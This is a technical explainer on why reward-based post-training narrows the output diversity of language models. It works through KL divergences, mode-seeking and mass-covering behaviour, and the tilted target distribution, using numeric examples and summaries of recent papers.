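# Mode-seeking objectives and why reward maximization concentrates probability mass

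## Language models as distributions, and what reward training changes

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, which produces a base model. They then train it further (post-training) to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. Several stages of post-training reward the model for responses that people prefer or that an automatic checker accepts. Post-trained models generally give better answers than base models, but they also tend to give less varied ones, so someone who asks for ten short stories may get ten versions of much the same story. Researchers call this effect diversity collapse or, in much of the literature, "mode collapse". *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on how users experience the effect, mentions models that steer unrhymed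 verse back into rhyme and models that cannot produce random numbers. Most explanations treat the model as a probability distribution and describe where training moves the probability.

### A distribution over responses

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, the software draws one according to those probabilities, and the step repeats with the new token added to the text. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

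π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The model assigns a probability to every possible response this way, so it defines a distribution over responses. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy and is usually written π.

In an invented example, a model given the prompt "Name a prime number between 20 and 30" always writes the digit 2 first, followed by 3 with probability 0.5, or by 9 or 7 with probability 0.25 each. The response "23" therefore has probability 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, while "29" and "27" have 0.25 each. Only "27" is incorrect. Reward training might then change the probabilities of "23", "29" and "27" to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, respectively.

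Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) ln π(y), measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, where the sum runs over all responses. Before training, the entropy is 0.5 × 0.693 + 2 × 0.25 × 1.386 = 1.04, close to the maximum for three responses, ln 3 = 1.10. After training, it is 0.39. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of responses, which falls from 2.8 to 1.5.

A mode is a peak of the distribution, here "23", both before and after training. No single long response, such as an essay or proof, has much probability of appearing word for word, so for long responses researchers usually use "mode" to mean a cluster of similar responses, such as all the solutions that use one method. A policy can lose such a cluster even though each string in it keeps some tiny probability.

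The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from one distribution to another, KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/p(y)), averages the logarithm of how much more probable each response is under π than under p, over samples from π. It is zero when the distributions are identical. With the trained policy as π and the original one as p, the example has one term of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.53 and two terms of 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.25) = −0.08 each, which add up to 0.37. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping the two distributions gives 0.51. It is called reverse KL when the policy comes first and forward KL when the policy comes second. A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so practitioners sample from the policy and average the difference in log-probability. Lambert shows how to do this in a few lines of code in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training.

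### Four ways to train after pretraining

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with responses written by people or another model, and train the model to raise the probability of each token in those responses. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the effect of post-training as a whole with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences and stops. SFT teaches the model the basic habit of answering, which later stages build on by aiming to improve the quality of the answers.

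In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns any response a numerical reward r. The policy then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. RLHF scores the whole response, whereas SFT works token by token, and RLHF also gives the model examples of what to avoid. Because the reward model is a proxy for human judgment, optimizing the policy too hard against it will favor responses that it mistakenly scores highly.

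Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. The program compares a final answer with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and usually returns 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Most of the RLVR experiments discussed below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, GRPO samples a group of responses, commonly 8 or 16, and reinforces each according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. A group provides no training signal if its responses are all correct or all incorrect.

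Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from comparisons, as RLHF does, but needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples from the policy. It trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using the model before DPO training as the baseline. DPO is derived from the same objective as RLHF, so an analysis of that objective is relevant to DPO too.

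### The shared objective

Before reward training starts, trainers usually set aside a frozen copy of the model, the reference model π_ref. They then look for the policy that earns a high reward without moving too far from this copy:

maximize over π:  E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] − β · D(π, π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward over the policy's own responses. D measures the difference between the two distributions, and β, the penalty strength, sets how much that difference reduces the objective. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write the objective in this general form, where D can be any f-divergence (a measure of difference defined by a convex function f). In practice, almost everyone has used the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref).

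With a reward of 1 for either prime and 0 for 27, the original policy in the example has an average reward of 0.75 and no penalty. The trained policy has an average reward of 0.95, minus a penalty that grows with β. When β is small, the reward matters more than the penalty. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.037 and the trained policy's total is 0.91, well above the original's 0.75. If β is 1, the penalty is 0.37 and the total falls to 0.58, below the original's.

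Many RLVR recipes now set β to zero, which removes the KL penalty to the reference model. Lambert's lecture lists GLM-5 and the Kimi line up to K3 as examples. Training still works without the penalty because a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model. In these recipes, the original model matters only as a starting point, and any narrowing of the policy must come from something other than a KL penalty.

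### Success in one attempt and in many

For tasks with a checker, the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a single response to a problem is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@1 is just p. Evaluators estimate it by drawing n responses, counting the c correct ones, and computing 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They then average over the problems in a benchmark.

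A model can gain on pass@1 and lose on pass@k because both scores are averages over problems. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves one with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.05. The trained model solves the easier problem with probability 0.95 and never solves the harder one. Average pass@1 rises from 0.275 to 0.475. With four attempts, however, the base model scores higher, at 0.56 against 0.50, and with 64 attempts the scores are 0.98 and 0.50. When k is large, a problem the model solves only occasionally counts almost as much as one it always solves. Pass@k therefore falls when a problem's success rate drops to zero, but barely changes when the model improves on problems it already solves half of the time.

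Real accuracy distributions have changed in the same way. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the success rates of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the Minerva mathematics benchmark before and after RLVR. After training, more problems had a success rate near 1, fewer had a rate of 0.1 or 0.2, and more had a rate of exactly 0.

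Pass@k is a limited measure of variety, though, because it depends on the total probability of a correct response and not on how the correct responses differ. In the prime-number example, a policy that gives 23 and 29 a probability of 0.475 each has the same pass@k, at every k, as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.05. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) observed this limitation in practice in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*. They trained a small 1.5-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic, once with GRPO and once by fine-tuning it on its own shortest correct solutions. The entropy of its final answers fell under GRPO and rose under fine-tuning, and the GRPO model's correct solutions had about 15 percent less variety in their three-word sequences. Yet the pass@8 scores were 0.914 and 0.910, too close to tell apart. A steady pass@k is therefore poor evidence that variety has survived, although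 a fall at large k is decent evidence that some has been lost.

### What the theories have to explain

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics with GRPO. On MATH-500, a set of 500 such problems, pass@1 rose from 64.5 to 77.5 percent, while pass@256 fell from 96.2 to 93.0 percent. The drop in pass@256 looks small partly because the base model's score left little room for change. On the harder OlympiadBench, training with a plain policy-gradient method lowered pass@256 from 78.5 to 68.7 percent. The same pattern appears in a different task and model family. When Li and colleagues trained a Llama model to write database queries, its accuracy when using the most probable token at every step rose from 42.4 to 58.5 percent, while pass@16 fell from 75.0 to 67.7 percent.

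Yue and colleagues tested whether sampling more randomly would restore the variety lost in training. They raised the temperature, a setting that flattens the token probabilities before each draw, until the trained model's entropy matched that of its base model. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy accounts for only part of the gap.

For tasks without a checker, researchers measure variety by comparing the meanings of responses. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 responses per prompt from successive checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of open models, on 15 tasks ranging from arithmetic to story writing. The average semantic distance between responses fell from 0.32 in the base model to about 0.12 at the end of post-training. A related score, the effective number of dissimilar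 responses among the 16, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

The stage-by-stage results from Karouzos and colleagues suggest that reward maximization alone doesn't explain the loss of diversity. In the branch of the model family that reasons at length before it answers, SFT removed an average of 62 percent of the base model's semantic diversity, DPO removed another 4 percent, and RL restored 4 percent. In the branch that answers directly, the three stages removed 38, 23 and 5 percent. Models that went straight from pretraining to RL kept 93 percent on average. But on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the RL stage of the direct-answer branch removed 37 percent of the base model's diversity, far more than its 5 percent average. Reward training seems to narrow a model most on problems whose answers it can check. Much of the sameness that users notice in a finished model comes from elsewhere,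 though, and Karouzos and colleagues point to the fine-tuning data, which for the reasoning branch came from two teacher models.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the sameness is already latent in the base model. They fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, including a single metaphor that compared time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model did not use the sandwich metaphor, and 48 percent of its responses compared time to a river. Five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough for the model to learn it, so enough data can shift the base model's preferences. On this view, later training mostly amplifies preferences from pretraining. This is consistent with several theories of reward training, in which the reference model's preferences determine which responses remain likely after training.

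Some of the measured loss is also harmless, because it comes from removing wrong answers. If training removed only 27 from the prime-number example and kept 23 and 29 in their old ratio of two to one, entropy would still fall from 1.04 to 0.64. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a real narrowing among correct responses. They found that 83 percent of the drop remained among correct responses on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 38 percent on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Entropy does not always fall. Rath and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which GRPO raised the token entropy of two models that had already learned to reason from a teacher.

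Any narrowing that remains has several possible causes. Li and colleagues attribute it to the divergence, because a reverse-KL penalty only weakly discourages the policy from abandoning responses that the reference model could give. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes it to the target, the distribution that maximizes the objective, and argues that the RLVR objective does not depend on how a policy divides its probability among correct answers. Chen and colleagues attribute it mainly to the path of training. The policy learns from its own samples, so correct responses that are already common get reinforced more often, and their lead keeps growing after accuracy has levelled off. The reward itself may also be a cause, since a single reward model fitted to the judgments of people who disagree can make the majority's preference nearly the only response the policy gives.

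## What "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" mean, and when they hold

People who attribute diversity collapse to the choice of divergence usually rely on two labels. Reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" because minimizing it fits some high-probability regions of a target distribution well and leaves others out. Forward KL is called "mass-covering" because minimizing it puts probability everywhere the target does, even if the model then produces some poor outputs. Both labels come from a setting in which the model cannot match the target, and they describe the resulting approximation.

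### Where each direction becomes infinite

Reverse KL, Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/p(y)), weights each response by its probability under the policy π. A response with zero probability under π therefore adds nothing to the sum, however probable it is under the target p, while a response with positive probability under π and zero probability under p makes the sum infinite. Forward KL, Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/π(y)), weights each response by its probability under p instead, so a response adds nothing if it has zero probability under p, and makes the sum infinite if it has positive probability under p but zero probability under π.

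Suppose the target for the prime-number prompt gives 23 and 29 a probability of 0.5 each and 27 a probability of 0. A policy that always answers 23 has a reverse KL of ln 2 = 0.69 and an infinite forward KL. A policy that gives each prime 0.49 and the wrong answer, 27, 0.02 has a forward KL of 0.02 and an infinite reverse KL.

Reverse KL therefore stays finite when a policy leaves out part of the target. If the policy matches the target's proportions within a region of total probability m and gives zero probability to everything else, its reverse KL is −ln m. This is 0.69 when the policy leaves out half of the target's probability and 0.01 when it leaves out 1 percent. Language models never assign any token exactly zero probability, so in practice both divergences stay finite, but they can still become very large.

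### Labels from variational inference

The terms "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" come from variational inference, a set of methods for approximating distributions that are too complex to compute with. These methods replace such a distribution with the closest member of a simpler family. In *Divergence measures and message passing*, Minka (2005) chooses the approximation from a family fixed in advance, such as the Gaussians (bell curves). A Gaussian has one peak, so it cannot match a target with two well-separated peaks. Minimizing reverse KL places the Gaussian over one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it across both peaks and the valley between them. Fitting one Gaussian to a mixture of several is now the standard illustration, which *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) credits to Bishop's 2006 textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine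 Learning*.

Minka calls reverse KL "exclusive" and forward KL "inclusive". He also calls reverse KL "zero-forcing", because a zero in the target forces a zero in the approximation. In his example, the reverse KL approximation fits the peak with the most total probability, which isn't necessarily the tallest. Even if the target is a plateau formed by a hundred identical Gaussians in a row, the best single Gaussian under reverse KL is only as wide as one of them.

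Whether this is a fault depends on the use, and Minka concludes that no divergence is inherently superior. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) chose reverse KL for its mode-seeking behavior in *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets*. They trained simulated robots on recordings of several controllers, using a policy that outputs a single action in each situation. When the recorded actions form two clusters, an action halfway between them may be one that no controller took. Reverse KL avoids that action by committing the policy to one cluster.

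### A two-token example

The same compromise arises with text. Suppose a response has two tokens, each 0 or 1. The target gives 00 and 11 a probability of 0.49 each, and 01 and 10 a probability of 0.01 each. The model must draw the two tokens independently, so it can set how often each token is 0 but cannot make the second depend on the first.

| | Target | Best fit by forward KL | Best fit by reverse KL |
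|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 00 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.953 |
| Probability of 11 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Probability of 01 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.023 |
| Probability of 10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.023 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.60 | 2.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 1.27 | 0.67 |

A model that samples the two tokens independently minimizes forward KL by matching how often each token is 0 in the target. Each token is 0 half the time, so the model gives all four strings probability 0.25. It covers 00 and 11, but half of its output is 01 or 10, which the target almost never produces.

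The even spread fits badly under reverse KL because 01 and 10 are 25 times as probable as in the target. Making each token 0 with probability 0.976 lowers the divergence from 1.27 to 0.67 and almost eliminates 11. Putting nearly all the probability on 11 instead gives the same divergence, so the starting point of training determines which string the model favors.

Without that restriction, the second token can depend on the first, as it does in a language model. The model can then output 0 or 1 with equal probability and repeat that token with probability 0.98. This gives 00 and 11 probability 0.49 each and 01 and 10 probability 0.01 each, exactly as in the target. Both divergences are zero, so minimizing reverse KL no longer favors a single string. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same point with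 a figure. In it, a Gaussian shows the familiar mode-seeking and mass-covering behaviors, while a distribution with freely adjustable probabilities comes close to a many-peaked target under either direction of KL.

A restricted family is necessary but not sufficient for mode-seeking. If the target gave 00 and 11 a probability of 0.4 each and the other two strings 0.1 each, the best independent model under reverse KL would spread its probability evenly over all four strings, as it would under forward KL. The model begins to concentrate on one string only when 00 and 11 are more than e² (about 7.4) times as probable as 01 and 10. Below that ratio, the penalty for producing 01 and 10 is too small to outweigh the entropy the model would lose by concentrating.

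### Divergences between the two directions

Both directions belong to the f-divergences. Each member of this family has the form

D_f(π, p) = Σ p(y) f(π(y)/p(y))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The ratio π(y)/p(y) is 1 wherever the policy agrees with the target, and f sets the cost of departing from 1 in either direction. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives reverse KL, and f(t) = −ln t gives forward KL.

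The α-divergences are a subfamily that runs continuously from one direction to the other:

D_α(π, p) = (1 − Σ π(y)^α p(y)^(1−α)) / (α(1−α))

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) defines the α-divergence so that it approaches forward KL as α goes to 0 and reverse KL as α goes to 1. Minka's α is 1 minus this α. At α = 0.5, the divergence is a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance, which treats the policy and the target symmetrically.

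The generators that Kruszewski and colleagues list for the family penalize two kinds of error. The penalty is p(y)/α for omitting a response that the target includes, and π(y)/(1−α) for giving probability to a response that the target rules out. The first penalty becomes infinite as α goes to 0, and the second as α goes to 1. At α = 0.5, each penalty is twice the probability involved. In the two-token example, the best independent model spreads probability evenly until α reaches about 0.6, and favors one string beyond that.

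### Testing the labels on language models

Papers on language models often use these labels without stating the condition they depend on. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) calls forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking without mentioning what the model can represent. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) cites Minka for both behaviors, but mentions limited capacity only to explain why forward KL can make a model too diffuse.

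Both papers are about distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's token probabilities. Distillation is a good test of the labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" because the experimenter can read the target probabilities from the teacher, and there is no reward to complicate the result.

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, argue that neither label holds there. On their account, the labels depend on a student distribution with a single peak and on continuous distributions, whereas a language model chooses from a discrete vocabulary and can have many peaks. They fitted small artificial distributions with each direction, and after 200 passes both fits matched the target whatever its shape. They also derived the gradient of each divergence with respect to the student's logits,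 the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. With student probability q and teacher probability p for token j, the gradients are

forward KL: q_j − p_j

reverse KL: q_j · (ln(q_j/p_j) − KL(q‖p))

Both are zero for every token only when the student equals the teacher.

The proof is correct, but it assumes that training can adjust every logit freely. A real student uses the same parameters in millions of contexts, so improving its prediction in one context may worsen it in another. Discrete outputs do not by themselves rule out mode-seeking and mass-covering, since the two-token example is discrete and shows both. Wu and colleagues show that an unrestricted student has the same optimum under both directions of the KL divergence, which is consistent with variational inference. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) objects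 that the equivalence needs sufficient capacity and exact optimization, and that distillation of large models rarely provides either.

The gradients do differ in a way that doesn't depend on capacity. The reverse-KL gradient has the student's own probability as a factor, so a token that the student has nearly lost produces almost no signal. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens 0.5 each and the student gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The gradient on the neglected token is −0.499 under forward KL and −0.007 under reverse KL, about 70 times smaller. Both directions would eventually restore the token, but reverse KL starts far more slowly. *ToDi*, by Jung, Yoon and colleagues, reports a similar result from its own gradient analysis, where forward KL mainly raises tokens the student underestimates and reverse KL mainly lowers those it overestimates. In Wu and colleagues' artificial fits, forward KL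 fitted the teacher's most probable tokens first and reverse KL fitted the improbable ones first.

This matters because real distillation stops early. Wu and colleagues needed more than 50 passes over the data for the two directions to converge in their demonstrations, but trained their actual language models for 10 or 20. They distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 into one with 120 million parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter LLaMA into a 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLLaMA. On three sets of instructions, the students scored between 16 and 29 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer, and the two directions never differed by more than 1.7 points. Forward KL scored higher in one of the six comparisons and reverse KL in the other five. These small gaps are weak evidence about mode-seeking, because a student that always gives one good answer can score well on overlap.

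Zucchet and Linderman measured entropy instead, and found a clear effect of direction. They began with a toy model in which one shared matrix of weights has to produce the next-token probabilities for many contexts. With few contexts, the student matched the teacher and the direction made almost no difference. With more contexts than the matrix could accommodate, the two directions separated. Forward KL always left the student with a higher entropy than the teacher, and at the optimum the relation is exact:

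entropy of student = entropy of teacher + remaining forward KL

In the two-token example too, the target's entropy (0.79) plus the remaining divergence (0.60) equals the entropy of the even spread (1.39).

Reverse KL usually lowered the student's entropy, but it too raised entropy when there were too many contexts or the teacher was too diffuse, for much the same reason that the two-token model stops concentrating when the target is flatter. Zucchet and Linderman also tried mixtures of forward and reverse KL. Early in training, entropy fell smoothly as the mixture shifted toward reverse KL, but at convergence it dropped abruptly at a particular mixture.

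They then distilled instruction-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes into a base model with 0.6 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. For every teacher, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. Reverse KL is usually paired with on-policy training, in which the student learns from responses it generated itself, but on-policy training did not cause the drop in entropy. It raised entropy slightly compared with training on the teacher's responses, and the choice between forward and reverse KL had an effect two to three times as large.

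So the claim that the labels don't apply to language models is too strong, at least for training runs of ordinary length. The experiment does not show whether the student lacked the capacity to match its teacher or started too far away from it. Entropy is an indirect measure of mode-seeking, since a student can lower it by becoming more confident about each step of every solution method without abandoning any method. Each curve also came from a single training run.

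The mode-seeking effect can compound when the target changes during training. In self-distillation, the teacher is the student given extra information, such as feedback on an attempted solution, which already makes its outputs less varied. When Zucchet and Linderman trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model this way on chemistry questions, reverse KL made its entropy collapse, because each narrower student became the basis for a still narrower teacher. An equal mixture of forward and reverse KL kept entropy stable.

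However, minimizing forward KL does not generally prevent narrowing. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL to the distribution that produced its training data, yet Karouzos and colleagues found that it removed more diversity than any other stage. This is consistent with the entropy relation, which guarantees only that the student will be at least as varied as its teacher, because fine-tuning data vary much less than pretraining text.

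### A penalty and a distance to a target

In distillation, the divergence measures how far the policy is from the distribution it should copy. In reward training, it usually measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, which is only the starting point, and the reward is meant to move the policy away from it.

Li and colleagues call the reverse-KL penalty mode-seeking in this second role. The term-by-term argument still applies. In the prime-number example, a policy that drops 29 and keeps the others in proportion incurs a penalty of only 0.29β, whereas a forward-KL penalty would be infinite. But here the policy departs from the reference model because it trades the penalty off against reward, and it would do so even if its family could represent every distribution perfectly.

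A target does exist in reward training, although nobody writes it down in advance. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the objective with a reverse-KL penalty can be rewritten as

E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = constant − β · KL(π‖G)

where G is the tilted distribution, the reference model with each probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and the result normalized. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore the same as minimizing reverse KL to G. "Mode-seeking" in the sense of variational inference describes what happens if the policy cannot reach G. If it can reach G, any lack of variety in the result was already in G.

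Changing the penalty to forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), does not turn this into a forward-KL fit to G. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the new objective has a different optimum, and that its gradient is not the gradient of forward KL to any fixed target. The prime-number example shows how little the label predicts. With a reward of 1 for a prime, 0 for 27, and β = 0.1, the optimal policies are:

| | 23 | 29 | 27 |
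|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Optimum with reverse-KL penalty | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.00002 |
| Optimum with forward-KL penalty | 0.651 | 0.326 | 0.023 |

The forward-KL penalty leaves more probability on the wrong answer. It does not make the correct answers more equally likely, and 23 remains exactly twice as probable as 29 under both penalties.

Minimizing forward KL to G itself would mean fine-tuning the model on samples from G, which are hard to obtain. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that generating many responses and fine-tuning on those with a high reward approximates this. It isn't always obvious which direction of KL a training run has used. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work by Tang and Munos suggesting that GRPO may have estimated forward KL by accident, and Zucchet and Linderman mention a self-distillation paper that reports reverse KL while its code computes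 forward KL.

Kruszewski and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by choosing the target first. Their target, the filtered model, is the reference model with all incorrect responses removed and the correct ones left in their original proportions. They measure the policy's distance from it with an α-divergence, so "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" have their original meaning. They also attribute the loss of diversity in ordinary RLVR to reverse KL, which they say makes the policy neglect parts of a target that may itself be diverse. That explanation requires that the policy not match its target. A language model can in principle represent any distribution over responses, because each token can depend on all the tokens before it. The mismatch would therefore have to come from the model's finite, shared parameters or from the course of training. GX-Chen and colleagues argue instead that with common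 settings the target itself is narrow, so even a policy that matched it exactly would have collapsed.

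## The distribution that a KL-regularized objective aims at

The reference model, the rewards and the penalty strength β determine the target distribution of reward training, so we can calculate how narrow that distribution is without training a model.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several responses if they tie. Better exploration or a perfect reward would not change this, because any probability on a lower-scoring response reduces the expected reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure to collapse to expected reward itself. On that account, the KL penalty only opposes this pressure, and developers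 have to tune it carefully.

### Deriving the tilted distribution

With a reverse-KL penalty, the target is the tilted distribution, G. Its derivation starts by writing the objective as a single sum over responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) )

This would be −β times a reverse KL divergence if the terms π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) added up to 1. They add up to some other number, Z, and dividing each of them by Z gives G:

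G(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖G)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals G, so G is the unique optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the same identity and notes that it still determines the best available policy when a model cannot represent G.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and G as the posterior. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a response is inoffensive and β = 1, G is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the response being inoffensive. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the likelihood to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had all found the response inoffensive.

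Korbak and colleagues conclude that this formula explains how models trained with a KL penalty keep the fluency and diversity of the original model. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same formula and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They disagree mostly about the size of β.

### Four responses at different penalty strengths

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0.8, 0.7, 1.0 and 0.0. The best response, C, is fairly rare. The table shows the tilted distribution at several values of β, with divergence and entropy in nats (natural-log units).

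| β | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL from reference | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.76 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.278 | 0.188 | 0.023 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.458 | 0.167 | 0.374 | 0.001 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.291 | 0.064 | 0.645 | 0.000 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.005 | 0.938 | 0.000 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 0.25 |
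| 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 0.00 |

At β = 1, the target is close to the reference model. At β = 0.1, D has almost no probability, which is no loss, but A and B have also become less likely, although their rewards are not much below C's. At β = 0.01, A has a probability of about 7 in a billion.

With β = 0.1, a policy that always answers C has a reward of 1 and a KL of 1.90, so it scores 0.810. The tilted distribution G is more varied and scores only slightly higher, at 0.854. The difference of 0.044 matches the identity, since it equals β times the divergence of the always-C policy from G, or 0.1 × ln(1/0.645).

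### The odds between two responses

Z is the same for every response, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another. GX-Chen and colleagues use this to compare any two responses directly:

ln( G(y₁)/G(y₂) ) = ln( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β

The log-odds between two responses in the target are their log-odds in the reference model plus their reward difference divided by β. For C against A, this is −1.20 + 0.2/β, which is zero at β ≈ 0.166. As β decreases past this value, C replaces A as the most probable response. C overtakes B at a higher value, β ≈ 0.43, because B is less probable than A in the reference model and C's reward exceeds B's by more than it exceeds A's.

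When the reference model gives two responses the same probability, their odds in the target distribution depend only on the reward gap and β. A gap of 0.1 gives odds of 1.1 to 1 at β = 1, 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.1, and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the odds are e¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. No realistic amount of sampling would then produce the lower-scoring response, even if the gap were only noise in the reward model. If the gap reflects how many people prefer one response to the other, a modest majority can have the same effect.

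GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula by training a distribution over 100 tokens with freely adjustable probabilities. Two groups of tokens had high rewards, 0.75 and 1.0. The lower-reward group was more likely under the reference model, with a log-probability of about −4.05 compared with −5.95 for the other. The formula predicts that the preference between them should switch at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132, and in their runs it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. This confirms the algebra when nothing prevents the policy from reaching its target, but a language model may not reach it.

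### What β controls

β works as an exchange rate between reward and log-probability, since one unit of reward is worth 1/β nats. At β = 0.001, a response that is a million times rarer than another in the reference model needs a reward only 0.014 higher to draw level with it. At β = 1 it would need 13.8 more. Dividing all the rewards by ten has the same effect on the target as multiplying β by ten, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model, its average score from the reward model rose from 10.9 to 14.8 under GRPO. At β = 0.05, a difference of that size between two responses would be worth about 77 nats.

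The tilted distribution G also has the smallest KL from the reference model of any policy with the same average reward. Among those policies, the objective differs only in the KL penalty, and G maximizes the objective, so its KL must be the smallest. In the four-response example, no policy can average a reward of 0.92 with a KL much below 0.68.

The first gains in reward require little divergence from the reference model, and later ones require more. For small departures from the reference model, the gain along the tilted family is approximately σ·√(2·KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards under the reference model. At β = 1, the approximation gives a gain of 0.034, and the actual gain is 0.031. Korbak and colleagues cite a finding by Bai and colleagues that reward grows roughly with the square root of KL during RLHF, and say that the Bayesian account does not yet explain it.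 The approximation partly explains this finding for policies that stay close to the tilted family during training.

How far a given β moves a model also depends on how good the model already is. Dymetman calculates this for a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. For 90 percent of the target's responses to be correct, β must be 0.23 if the reference model is correct 10 percent of the time, and 0.45 if it is correct half the time. If the reference model is already correct 90 percent of the time, no tilting is needed and β is infinite. Dymetman suggests that developers choose the success rate they want and calculate β from it, which requires an estimate of the reference model's own success rate. Within a single training run, one β covers prompts of very different difficulty, so its effect varies between prompts.

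### When tilting raises entropy

The entropy fell at every step in the table, but with other rewards it can rise first. Suppose the reference model gives one response a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, with rewards of 0.8 and 1.0. The reference entropy is 0.33. As β falls, the rarer response becomes more probable, and at β ≈ 0.091 the two are equally likely and the entropy reaches its maximum of 0.69. At β ≈ 0.046 the original proportions have reversed, so the entropy is 0.33 again, and it falls towards zero as β decreases further.

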